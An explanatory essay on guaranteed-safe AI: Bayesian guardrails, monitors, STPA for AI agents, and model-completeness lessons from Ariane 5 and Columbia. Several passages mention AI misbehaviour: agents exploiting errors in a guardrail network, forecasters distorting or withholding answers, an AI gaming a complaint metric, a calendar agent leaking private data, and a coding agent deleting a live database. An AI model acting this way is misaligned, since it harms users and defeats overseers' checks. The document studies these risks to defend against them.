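The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. It blocks an action if any theory it kept predicts a probability of harm above a limit $C$.

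Suppose there are four theories, $\alpha$ is 0.03 and $C$ is 5%.

| Theory | Weight | Share of weight down to this row | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1% |
| C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 20% |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 90% |

The weighted average of the predictions is about 2%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. The cautious guardrail discards only theory D. It blocks the action because theory C, which has a weight of 4%, predicts a 20% chance of harm.

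Let $i^*$ be the true theory and $K$ the set of theories that the guardrail keeps. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every action,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid i^*) \le \max_{i \in K} P(\text{harm} \mid i)$$

The proof uses the fact that, when the true theory generates the data, Bayesian updating does not increase the inverse of its weight on average. The chance that the true theory's weight ever drops below $\delta P(i^*)$ is therefore at most $\delta$. As long as the weight stays above that level, it exceeds $\alpha$, so the guardrail keeps the true theory in its set. The largest prediction in the set is then at least as high as the true theory's prediction.

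If the four theories started with equal weights, $P(i^*)$ is 0.25 and $\delta$ has to exceed $0.03/0.25 = 0.12$, so the guarantee holds with about 88% probability. An $\alpha$ just below 0.01 would raise this to about 96%, but the guardrail would then keep theory D and treat the action as 90% likely to cause harm.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is among the candidates, just as Fulton and Platzer's theorem assumes that one of their models of the road is correct. It also requires a definition of harm, exact weights and a way to find the most pessimistic theory. Bengio and colleagues list open problems in putting this into practice, including the risk that an agent learns to exploit mistakes in a neural network that approximates the calculation.

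They tested the guardrail on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever pays a random reward, and the machine explodes if a reward is too high, so the pursuit of reward conflicts with safety. A hidden string of ten binary digits determines the average rewards, which gives 1,024 theories with equal prior weights. For a 95% guarantee, $\alpha$ has to be below

$$\frac{0.05}{1024} \approx 0.00005$$

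When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. Intermediate values worked about as well as averaging the theories, but the theorem provides no guarantee once $\alpha$ reaches $1/1024$. When $\alpha$ was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. A realistic set would contain far more than 1,024 theories about the world, which would worsen the conflict between a meaningful guarantee and a usable guardrail.

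More data doesn't always help identify the right theory of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody *records* it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories predict the same data, and their relative weights never change. If a harm goes unrecorded, the theory about records fits the data better and gains weight. In the puddle example, nobody logs the wet coat, so a theory in which splashing is harmless gains weight with every drive. A small enough $\alpha$ would probably keep both theories in the set for a while, but it would also block more actions.

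### LawZero and the honest forecaster

An AI with aims of its own might also distort the forecasts it makes. In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build a forecaster without aims, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Bengio calls this forecaster Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) had set out the idea that February.

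In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes a system without goals or memory that estimates how probable a statement is, given others. It would treat what people write as evidence about those people, not as the truth. A guardrail could use it to estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. LawZero planned to begin with open-source models, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025).

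In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was now very confident that AI without hidden goals was possible. On 2 July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for a predictor without such goals. Bengio had told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April that he believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late because matching the most advanced models is so expensive.

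Honest answers can still be incomplete. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a predictor might withhold knowledge but would not lie. A guardrail would therefore have to treat a missing or uncertain answer as a reason to block the action. A predictor that has never learned about some kind of harm can also honestly give it a low probability. None of the gaps in the earlier cases arose because a forecaster lied.

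### Can people model the relevant world?

The argument for guaranteed safe AI has four premises: people can model the relevant part of the world, they can specify harm, a computer can check the proof, and the deployed system will stay within the model.

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) disputes that people can model enough of the world. He argues that proofs are about symbols, whereas predictions about physical things depend on approximations and necessarily incomplete measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that people have to infer from data.

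Their main reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

A plan of 1,000 steps keeps a 99.9% guarantee if the error rate per step, $\epsilon$, is one in a million, but only a 37% guarantee if it is one in a thousand. This rate has to cover what the model omits as well as what it gets wrong. Engineers can estimate how often a forecast disagrees with their measurements, but that estimate leaves out any harm that doesn't change a measurement.

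Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can carry out a complicated plan to take control only if accurate world models are possible, in which case people could build one for the verifier. This is a reasonable answer for deliberate, long-range plans, but it doesn't cover accidents, which can happen without an accurate model. For example, the coding agent at PocketOS deleted a live database, apparently mistaking it for a test copy.

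They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a formal model these are at least written down. That makes the assumptions easier to challenge, although a reader of the model still has to think of whatever is missing.

The best reply may be to start with narrow uses. To prove that an AI has translated a program correctly from one language to another, the verifier needs only the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Other examples are a login system that nobody can get past without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. These guarantees would be valuable, but they would not extend to an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company.

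### Can people specify harm?

Even with a good model, someone has to specify which outcomes count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it. A rule that the chatbot must never give advice it *believes* to be harmful avoids this problem, but the verifier then needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

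Engineers can use a simpler measure in place of harm, such as the number of complaints. An AI that optimises strongly may then satisfy the measure while still doing harm, for instance by discouraging people from complaining. Learning the specification from human choices doesn't fully solve this, because different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data.

The paper replies that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should do. It suggests rules that are stricter than necessary, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. It also recommends writing rules for whole systems. Nobody can state formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian in an image, but "the car must not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise.

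Ammann suggests another form, an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Like the impact measures that use inaction as a baseline, this works poorly where doing nothing is dangerous. She also expects that once machines do most of the proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and people will need better tools to audit them. This premise therefore becomes more important as automated proof improves.

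### Can a computer check the proof?

This premise is now the easiest to defend. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but the program that checks it can be a few hundred lines long, and people can inspect that program without understanding the proof. The usual objection is that the labour of proving software correct has grown steeply with the software's size. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over this labour, and ARIA has since built its programme around that expectation. They suggest training the proving AI only on mathematics and computer science and connecting it only to a proof checker, so that it knows little about the world and has no way to act on it.

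Neural networks are harder to verify than ordinary programs. One way to verify them is to find a *certificate*, a mathematical function whose existence implies that the system is safe. For the water tank, it could be a function that is positive at every safe level and that the controller keeps above zero. An AI can search for such a function, and checking a proposed one takes far less computation than finding it.

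A valid proof may still be about the wrong system. Ammann points out that a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the machine they are assessing. Dickson similarly objects that someone who receives a physical machine can't confirm its behaviour from the proof alone and would have to keep inspecting the machine.

### Will the deployed system stay within the model?

Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the AI while it runs and disabling it if observations suggest the world model is wrong. Because switching off a car's controller at speed is dangerous, they also propose a backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state. For self-driving cars, the backup would follow fewer rules and rely on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. A developer could also permit an AI to operate only for a limited time and verify it again before renewing the permission,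 so each proof has to cover a shorter period.

These measures make the guarantee less brittle and are a better answer than insisting that the first model be perfect. But like the runtime tests for the water tank, they can react too late, and they check only what the model contains.

Deployment can also change the world that the engineers modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues say that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. They raise this as an objection to road tests, but it applies equally to a proof that assumes drivers will behave as they did before the cars were deployed.

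### Putting people's responses inside the model

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that a safety analysis has to include how people respond to an AI. For example, suppose a child asks a chatbot for help heating food, and the chatbot tells the child to put the food in a bowl. The reply contains nothing dangerous, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A check that predicted the child's next steps could change "a bowl" to "a microwave-safe bowl".

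Their model contains the state of the world $s$, the AI's internal state and the person's internal state, which includes beliefs and intentions. The world changes with both parties' actions:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\, a_t^{\text{AI}},\, a_t^{\text{H}})$$

The person's internal state also changes in response to what the AI does, and the AI can't observe it directly. Bajcsy and Fisac want the AI to keep people safe under "any conceivable human behavior", including suitably pessimistic cases. The conversation then becomes a game in which the AI looks for replies that stay safe even if the person responds badly.

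*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a working guardrail. The guardrail is a small language model that reads a text description of the situation, predicts whether the agent's action would make a later failure unavoidable, and substitutes a safer action if so. It learns to make these predictions from the outcomes of simulated runs, much as the latent safety filters for robot arms do.

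In one test, a shopping agent had a cart worth $469.89, a budget of $50 and time to remove only five of the seven items. An unguarded agent removed cheaper items first and ended with a bill of $118.98. The guardrail left two items that cost $40.94 together. It succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o, a much larger model without special training.

In a driving test, the guardrail chose all the steering commands and reached the goal safely in 77% of runs. A controller with access to the exact positions managed 85%. GPT-5, the best of the general-purpose language models tested without special training, managed 40%. A separate controller trained on a language model's judgements of single actions managed 44%. The guardrail overestimated its fallback's ability to recover, approving 44% of the actions from which the fallback then failed to do so.

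In the most relevant test, the guardrail could only advise a human driver, simulated by another language model. The researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre and left the guardrail to decide when to give the advice and how to phrase it.

| Simulated driver | Failures without guardrail | Failures with guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 55% | 25% |
| Follows advice only if it seems urgent | 68% | 57% |

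The guardrail adapted its wording to the driver, for example by stressing the danger and putting the direction in capitals. It helped both drivers, but changing how the driver responded to advice more than doubled the remaining failures. Real drivers may differ from both. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs simulators with reliable safety outcomes, which many uses of AI lack. Training also rewarded the guardrail for what happened on the road, so persuasive wording can earn reward whether or not the advice is accurate.

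### Can engineers bound human behaviour?

Engineers can often find a bound on a physical disturbance that holds whatever happens. An aircraft's engines limit its thrust, and safety analyses of mid-air collisions use that limit. Similarly, a pedestrian who stands 15 metres from a car's path and can run at most 5 metres per second needs at least 3 seconds to reach it, whatever the pedestrian intends.

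A person's possible responses to a sentence have no comparable limit. If the model allows everything a child could do in a kitchen, the guardrail has no permissible action, because the child could microwave a metal bowl after any answer or none. The tank's controller had the same problem when the engineers added a limit for water on the floor. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which the model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person and the verifier checks them all. This makes the assumption about behaviour easy to inspect, but somebody still has to choose which behaviours to include.

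Data can help to choose the range of human responses that a safety check covers. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that AI models trained on large records of human behaviour will supply realistic ranges, though they regard the right degree of pessimism as an open problem. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users when they wrote. If each user responded once a week, a range covering 99.9% of responses would miss 100,000 every week. Those responses may not stay rare, because people learn and sometimes try to defeat a safeguard.

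Limiting what a response can cause is often easier than predicting the response. If the shopper gives the agent a prepaid card with $50 on it, neither can spend more than $50 with it, however badly the agent advises or the shopper reacts. This works for money because a bank can enforce the limit, but there is no similar way to limit the harm from bad medical advice.

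## How to decide what the model must contain

Few harms have a limit as firm as the one on the shopper's prepaid card, so engineers usually have to decide which variables, actors and effects to put in the model. Several engineering fields have methods for this, but most only help engineers choose among things that somebody has already written down.

### Tracing dependencies back from the rule

*Cone-of-influence reduction* starts from the specification and works backwards. It comes from model checking, in which a program searches the states of a model for violations of a rule. The model has to be *factored*, which means that it describes the state with separate variables and gives each variable $v_k$ its own equation $f_k$ for its next value. Kofroň, in *Abstractions and Symmetries*, defines the cone $C$ as the smallest set that contains every variable in the rule and satisfies

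$$v_k \in C \ \text{ and } \ f_k \text{ depends on } v_j \ \Rightarrow\ v_j \in C$$

In practice, an engineer lists the variables in the rule, adds every variable their equations use, and repeats this until the list stops growing. The engineer can then delete the rest. A theorem guarantees that the smaller model satisfies the rule exactly when the full model does.

Take a car with six variables and a rule that the gap to the nearest pedestrian must stay above 1 metre.

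| Variable | Its next value depends on |
|---|---|
| Gap to the pedestrian | gap, speed |
| Speed | speed, braking, ice |
| Braking | gap |
| Ice on the road | ice |
| Puddle beside the pedestrian | puddle |
| Wetness of the pedestrian's coat | coat, puddle, speed, gap |

The gap depends on the speed, so the speed joins the cone. Braking and ice join too, because they affect the speed, and neither depends on anything outside the cone. The puddle and the coat are left out, which shrinks the model from a million states to 10,000 if every variable has ten possible values. The theorem correctly allows this, because water can't affect whether the car keeps its distance. The coat depends on the speed, but the method adds a variable's causes to the cone, not its effects. If the engineers add a rule that the coat must stay dry, the coat and the puddle join the cone.

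The method is more useful when the specification is right but the model is wrong. For the pan of wax, tracing back from the 72 °C rule would have shown that the filter needed the temperature, which a colour camera doesn't measure.

Engineers mostly use such methods to save computing time. *SCR3* describes a check of a car's cruise control that involved 47 variables and had not finished after two days. Removing variables that the rule didn't use was the most effective remedy. *Task Scoping* (Kumar, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar method to planning, starting from a goal instead of a rule. In one Minecraft task with about $10^{135}$ states, deleting the irrelevant parts cut the planning time from over 57 minutes to just over 3.5.

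Their method also shows how a side effect can be left out of a model. In one example, an agent moves its hand around a playroom and flicks a thermostat if it is in the way. The goal doesn't involve the temperature, so the algorithm merges "move the hand" and "move the hand and flick the thermostat" into a single action. It records the temperature as a side effect for bookkeeping but omits it from the finished model.

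A safety engineer could keep those notes. In the car example, they would list only the coat, because it is the only variable outside the cone that the car's speed affects. Someone reading the list could then decide whether the coat needed a rule. But the list can contain only variables from the full model, so that model must already include the coat.

### Assuming the worst about what is left out

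When the rule depends on something that the engineers can't model in detail, they can let that part behave in any way that it possibly could. The water tank's shield treats the outflow this way. Such a model is called an *over-approximation* because it includes everything the real system can do and perhaps some things it can't. As *Exploiting Hierarchy in the Abstraction-Based Verification of Statecharts Using SMT Solvers* (2017) explains, a rule that holds in such a model also holds in the real system. Any real behaviour that broke the rule would appear in the model too.

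This reasoning works for rules about what must never happen, but not for claims about what remains possible, because the model's extra behaviour may include a possibility that the real system lacks. In an example from Kofroň, a traffic light goes from green to yellow to red and back to green. In a model that merges red and yellow into "stop", one stop signal can always follow another, but in the real light this happens only after yellow. A safety check relies on this kind of claim when it depends on a fallback action still being available, so engineers have to make separate, pessimistic assumptions about the fallback.

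Assuming the worst about everything usually blocks everything. Suppose a car drives past parked vans, and its model doesn't include who is behind them. If a person could appear directly in front of the car at any moment, the only safe speed is zero. A bound on the disturbance makes the check usable again. Let anyone who steps out walk at no more than 2 metres per second and have 3 metres to cover before reaching the car's path. The car then has 1.5 seconds to stop. If its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it can travel at up to

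$$1.5 \times 5 = 7.5\ \text{m/s}$$

or 27 kilometres per hour. For a child who runs out at 5 metres per second, the limit would be only 3 metres per second, so the guarantee is only as good as the bound.

Another way to avoid blocking everything is to add detail only where the coarse model raises false alarms. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* automates this:

1. Build a coarse model that over-approximates the system.
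2. Check it against the rule. If nothing breaks the rule, stop, because the real system can't break it either.
3. Otherwise, take the sequence of events that broke the rule and test whether the real system could produce it. If so, the danger is real.
4. If not, split some of the states that the coarse model had merged, so that this false alarm disappears, and return to step 2.

The starting model can be extremely simple. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes starting with no distinguishing properties. *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (2011) follows a version in which the coarse model hides variables that seem irrelevant to the rule.

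Suppose a check must stop a coding agent from destroying live data, and its first model treats all storage volumes alike. The check flags every volume deletion because any volume might hold live data. The hosting company's records show that volume 7 belongs to the staging environment, so flagging its deletion is a false alarm. With a refined model that distinguishes staging volumes from production volumes, the check permits the deletion of volume 7 and still blocks the deletion of production volumes.

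Step 3 requires something more detailed to test against. For software, this can be the program itself. For a street, it has to be a measurement or a person who goes and looks. After the Cruise collision, a worst-case model would have treated the hidden space under the car as occupied until somebody checked it. The same approach does not help with the wet coat, because no rule covers the coat. Its worst possible behaviour is therefore not a violation, and refinement starts only from violations.

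### Writing assumptions down and monitoring them

Whenever engineers leave something out of a model, they assume that it won't matter. An *assume-guarantee contract* states such assumptions explicitly. A component guarantees $G$ as long as its surroundings satisfy $A$, and engineers who connect two components check that the guarantee of one satisfies the assumption of the other. For a whole vehicle, the assumptions are called an *operational design domain*, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for.

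A person or a monitor then has to detect when an assumption stops holding. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor and tests them on a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The first checks that conditions are within the operational design domain, the second rejects images unlike the training data, and the third looks for anomalies in the model's internal states or outputs. They can complement one another, since an aircraft may be flying in permitted weather towards a kind of runway absent from the training data.

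An alarm is useless if it comes too late to act on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends specifying five things for every monitored assumption. The table lists them for Waymo's cars at dark traffic signals, using invented figures.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Remote staff answer each request within 30 seconds |
| Signal and update rate | Waiting time of the oldest request, every 5 seconds |
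| Threshold | 60 seconds |
| Response and deadline | Send no more cars towards dark signals, starting within a minute |
| Who confirms or resolves it | Duty manager |

In the earlier example of a growing queue, after six minutes the queue would have held only 24 cars, but the oldest request would have waited 60 seconds.

Whether an assumption holds isn't always a yes-or-no matter. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that monitors usually report only whether a constraint holds, although the system may be unable to determine its conditions with certainty. For example, a car might not be able to classify a drizzle as the rain its designers excluded.

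This method would have suited Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, because engineers could have used the network's records to test the assumption of isolation continuously. The assumption that the box-pushing robot's floor has no rug is just as easy to write down, but the robot cannot monitor it, so a person would have to check the room. Engineers will not arrange either kind of check for an assumption they don't realise they are making.

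### Starting from losses

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) starts from what people could lose. Safety engineers use it in aviation and for self-driving vehicles. It focuses on how the parts of a system interact, because a system can cause harm even when every part works as designed.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt it to software agents. In their example, an agent resolves clashes in a calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to a colleague. No single tool has malfunctioned. The analysis goes through these steps:

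1. List everyone whom the system affects, directly or indirectly. Here that means the user and the other people at the meeting.
2. Write down what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the colleagues value prompt notice of changes.
3. Turn each value into a loss, such as a leak of private information or a late notice.
4. Find the behaviour that could cause each loss, such as private details in an email.
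5. Decide which losses are worth preventing, and write a requirement for each.

Doshi and colleagues then turn the requirements into rules that software outside the agent can enforce. One rule is that an email must not contain anything that should be kept private from its recipient. They wrote a formal model of the agent's tools and used a program called Alloy to search all the model's possible runs up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks, but it found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule events. They tested the design, not a working agent, and the rules depend on correct labels for what is private. They also limit the method to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that can do anything.

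STPA also examines each command that a controller can give and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the Cruise car's pullover, they might be:

- The car pulls over when this causes harm, for example with a person underneath.
- The car doesn't pull over when it should, and stays in fast traffic after a minor bump.
- The car pulls over at the wrong time, before remote staff have looked at the scene.
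- The manoeuvre lasts too long, and the car keeps going after a wheel starts to slip.

An analyst who works through the first line has to consider where people might be after a collision. That could have led the analyst to include the space under the car in the model, even if no one had seen such an accident.

Researchers have only recently applied STPA to AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to a published safety argument for an advanced AI system and concluded that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that carries out hazard analyses. Among its findings are that somebody could steer the analysis by tampering with a system's description, and that the tool might email a report with unresolved errors. Such work becomes more important as engineers leave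 more of their hazard analysis to language models.

Of these methods, only STPA could readily add the wet coat to the model. The pedestrian is indirectly affected by the car and values dry clothes. The loss is a soaking, caused by driving fast through water close to somebody. This produces a new rule, and a cone-of-influence trace from that rule would add the puddle. Similarly, an analysis of PocketOS's system that started from the people renting cars would have included them in the model. But STPA can't prove that the list of people or losses is complete. An analyst who thinks of pedestrians only as people the car might hit will omit the coat, just as the original engineers did.

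### Weighing the cost of a variable

STPA can produce far more variables than anyone could afford to model. Each one may need sensors, computing time and, as Dietterich argued, more training data. A variable is worth including only if it could change the decision to allow or block an action, and if the harm this avoids exceeds the cost. Suppose the check makes $n$ decisions a year and the variable would change a share $q$ of them from "allow" to "block". If each change avoids an average harm of $h$ and costs $c$ in delay, and the variable costs $K$ a year to model, the engineers should include it if

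$$n\,q\,(h - c) > K$$

Let a fleet of robotaxis pass pedestrians 10 million times a year, 0.2% of the time at speed through a puddle. A splash costs the pedestrian \$15 in cleaning and annoyance, and slowing down costs \$1. Modelling puddles then saves

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.002 \times (15 - 1) = \$280{,}000$$

a year. If the puddle detector costs \$200,000 a year, it is worth having. If it also makes the cars slow down for 100,000 shiny dry patches, the saving falls to \$180,000 and it isn't. The colour of the pedestrian's coat is worth nothing to the check at any price. A white coat may cost more to clean, but the car should slow down for a black one too, so knowing the colour never changes the decision.

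The result also depends on whose losses count. The pedestrians pay for the cleaning, so a company that considers only its own costs would set $h$ to zero and leave the puddles out of the model.

The formula can't value a variable that nobody has thought of, because nobody can estimate $q$ or $h$ for it. But a company can estimate how much it is worth to search for such variables. If unmodelled hazards cause three incidents a year at \$100,000 each, and a yearly review would probably prevent one, the review is worth up to \$100,000. This estimate includes only recorded incidents.

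### Ariane 5: a simulated part in place of the real one

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) and its French counterpart, CNES, set up an independent inquiry. ESA announced the findings seven weeks later in *Ariane 501* (1996).

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part aligned the unit before launch. It served no purpose after liftoff but kept running for about 40 seconds, a feature that had helped Ariane 4 restart an interrupted countdown. The alignment software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal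 velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The engineers had not protected every conversion against such errors, because they wanted to keep the unit's computer within a maximum workload of 80%. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left this variable unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data.

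Before the launch, engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with purpose-built software modules in place of the two units. The project had first planned to connect the real units and feed them simulated signals. It reversed that decision in 1992, for several reasons:

- The units should already have passed their own tests.
- The test signals would not be precise enough.
- Real equipment can't simulate its own failures.
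- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid. But replacing a part with a simulation is reasonable only if earlier tests have covered that part completely. The earlier tests had not used Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification. The Board concluded that the engineers could have included almost the whole unit in the flight simulations, and that this could have revealed the failure. After the accident, a simulation with the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

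A written contract stating the unit's operating limits could have exposed the mismatch more easily. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that the unit's specification didn't state these limits, and that stating them would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory. Worst-case assumptions would have helped only if they had allowed both units to fail together. The simulations did include equipment failures, but the programme was concerned mainly with random faults. A backup protects well against those, but not against a design error in software that both units share.

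### Columbia: a damage model outside its tested range

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the launch of the space shuttle *Columbia*, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and struck the left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, hot air entered the wing through the resulting hole, the shuttle broke up, and all seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers assessed the damage while the shuttle was in orbit.

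They used Crater, a formula for how deep debris penetrates the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat:

$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\; d\; \rho_P^{0.27}\,(V - V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\;\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here $p$ is the depth. $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, $V$ is the perpendicular component of its velocity, and $V^*$ is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating. $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's strength and density.

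The formula returns an answer for debris of any size, but tests had covered only pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed they could hit the shuttle. The engineers' larger estimate of the foam was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the tested maximum. The Board's best estimate was 400 times that maximum.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which suggested that the wing might burn through. The engineers discounted this result because, they argued, Crater had overestimated the damage in tests and didn't include the stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The second argument has some merit, but the first doesn't, because those tests used small projectiles. The debris that hit the wing had 400 times their volume, and nobody knew how large Crater's error would be at that size, or even whether it would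 overestimate or underestimate the damage.

The hole was in the front edge of the wing, which had panels of reinforced carbon instead of tiles. The engineers assessed these panels with a similar formula, calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of their scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that it would not penetrate at that angle. Some of them were uncomfortable with this judgment, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

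On 24 January, the engineers briefed Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support. They stressed that they were using Crater on debris hundreds of times larger than its test pieces and that they didn't know exactly where the foam had hit. An hour later, McCormack summarised the results for the mission's managers. He called Crater the "official evaluation tool", mentioned uncertainty about the debris's size, position and angle, and reported no threat to the flight so far. According to the Board, the managers never received a full account of the assumptions and asked no technical questions.

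Photographs of the wing in orbit could have reduced the uncertainty. Staff made three requests for them, but managers decided not to pursue any. The managers wanted the engineers to show first that the images were necessary, which the engineers could not do without the images.

After the accident, investigators fired a 1.67-pound (0.76 kg) block of foam at 777 feet (237 metres) per second into a panel from another shuttle, making a hole of roughly 16 by 17 inches (41 by 43 centimetres). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged NASA's existing tools, including Crater, inadequate for evaluating such damage. It recommended validated, physics-based models with damage thresholds that trigger a response such as an inspection in orbit. A similar threshold for debris size would have required photographs before anyone had to decide whether to trust Crater's results.
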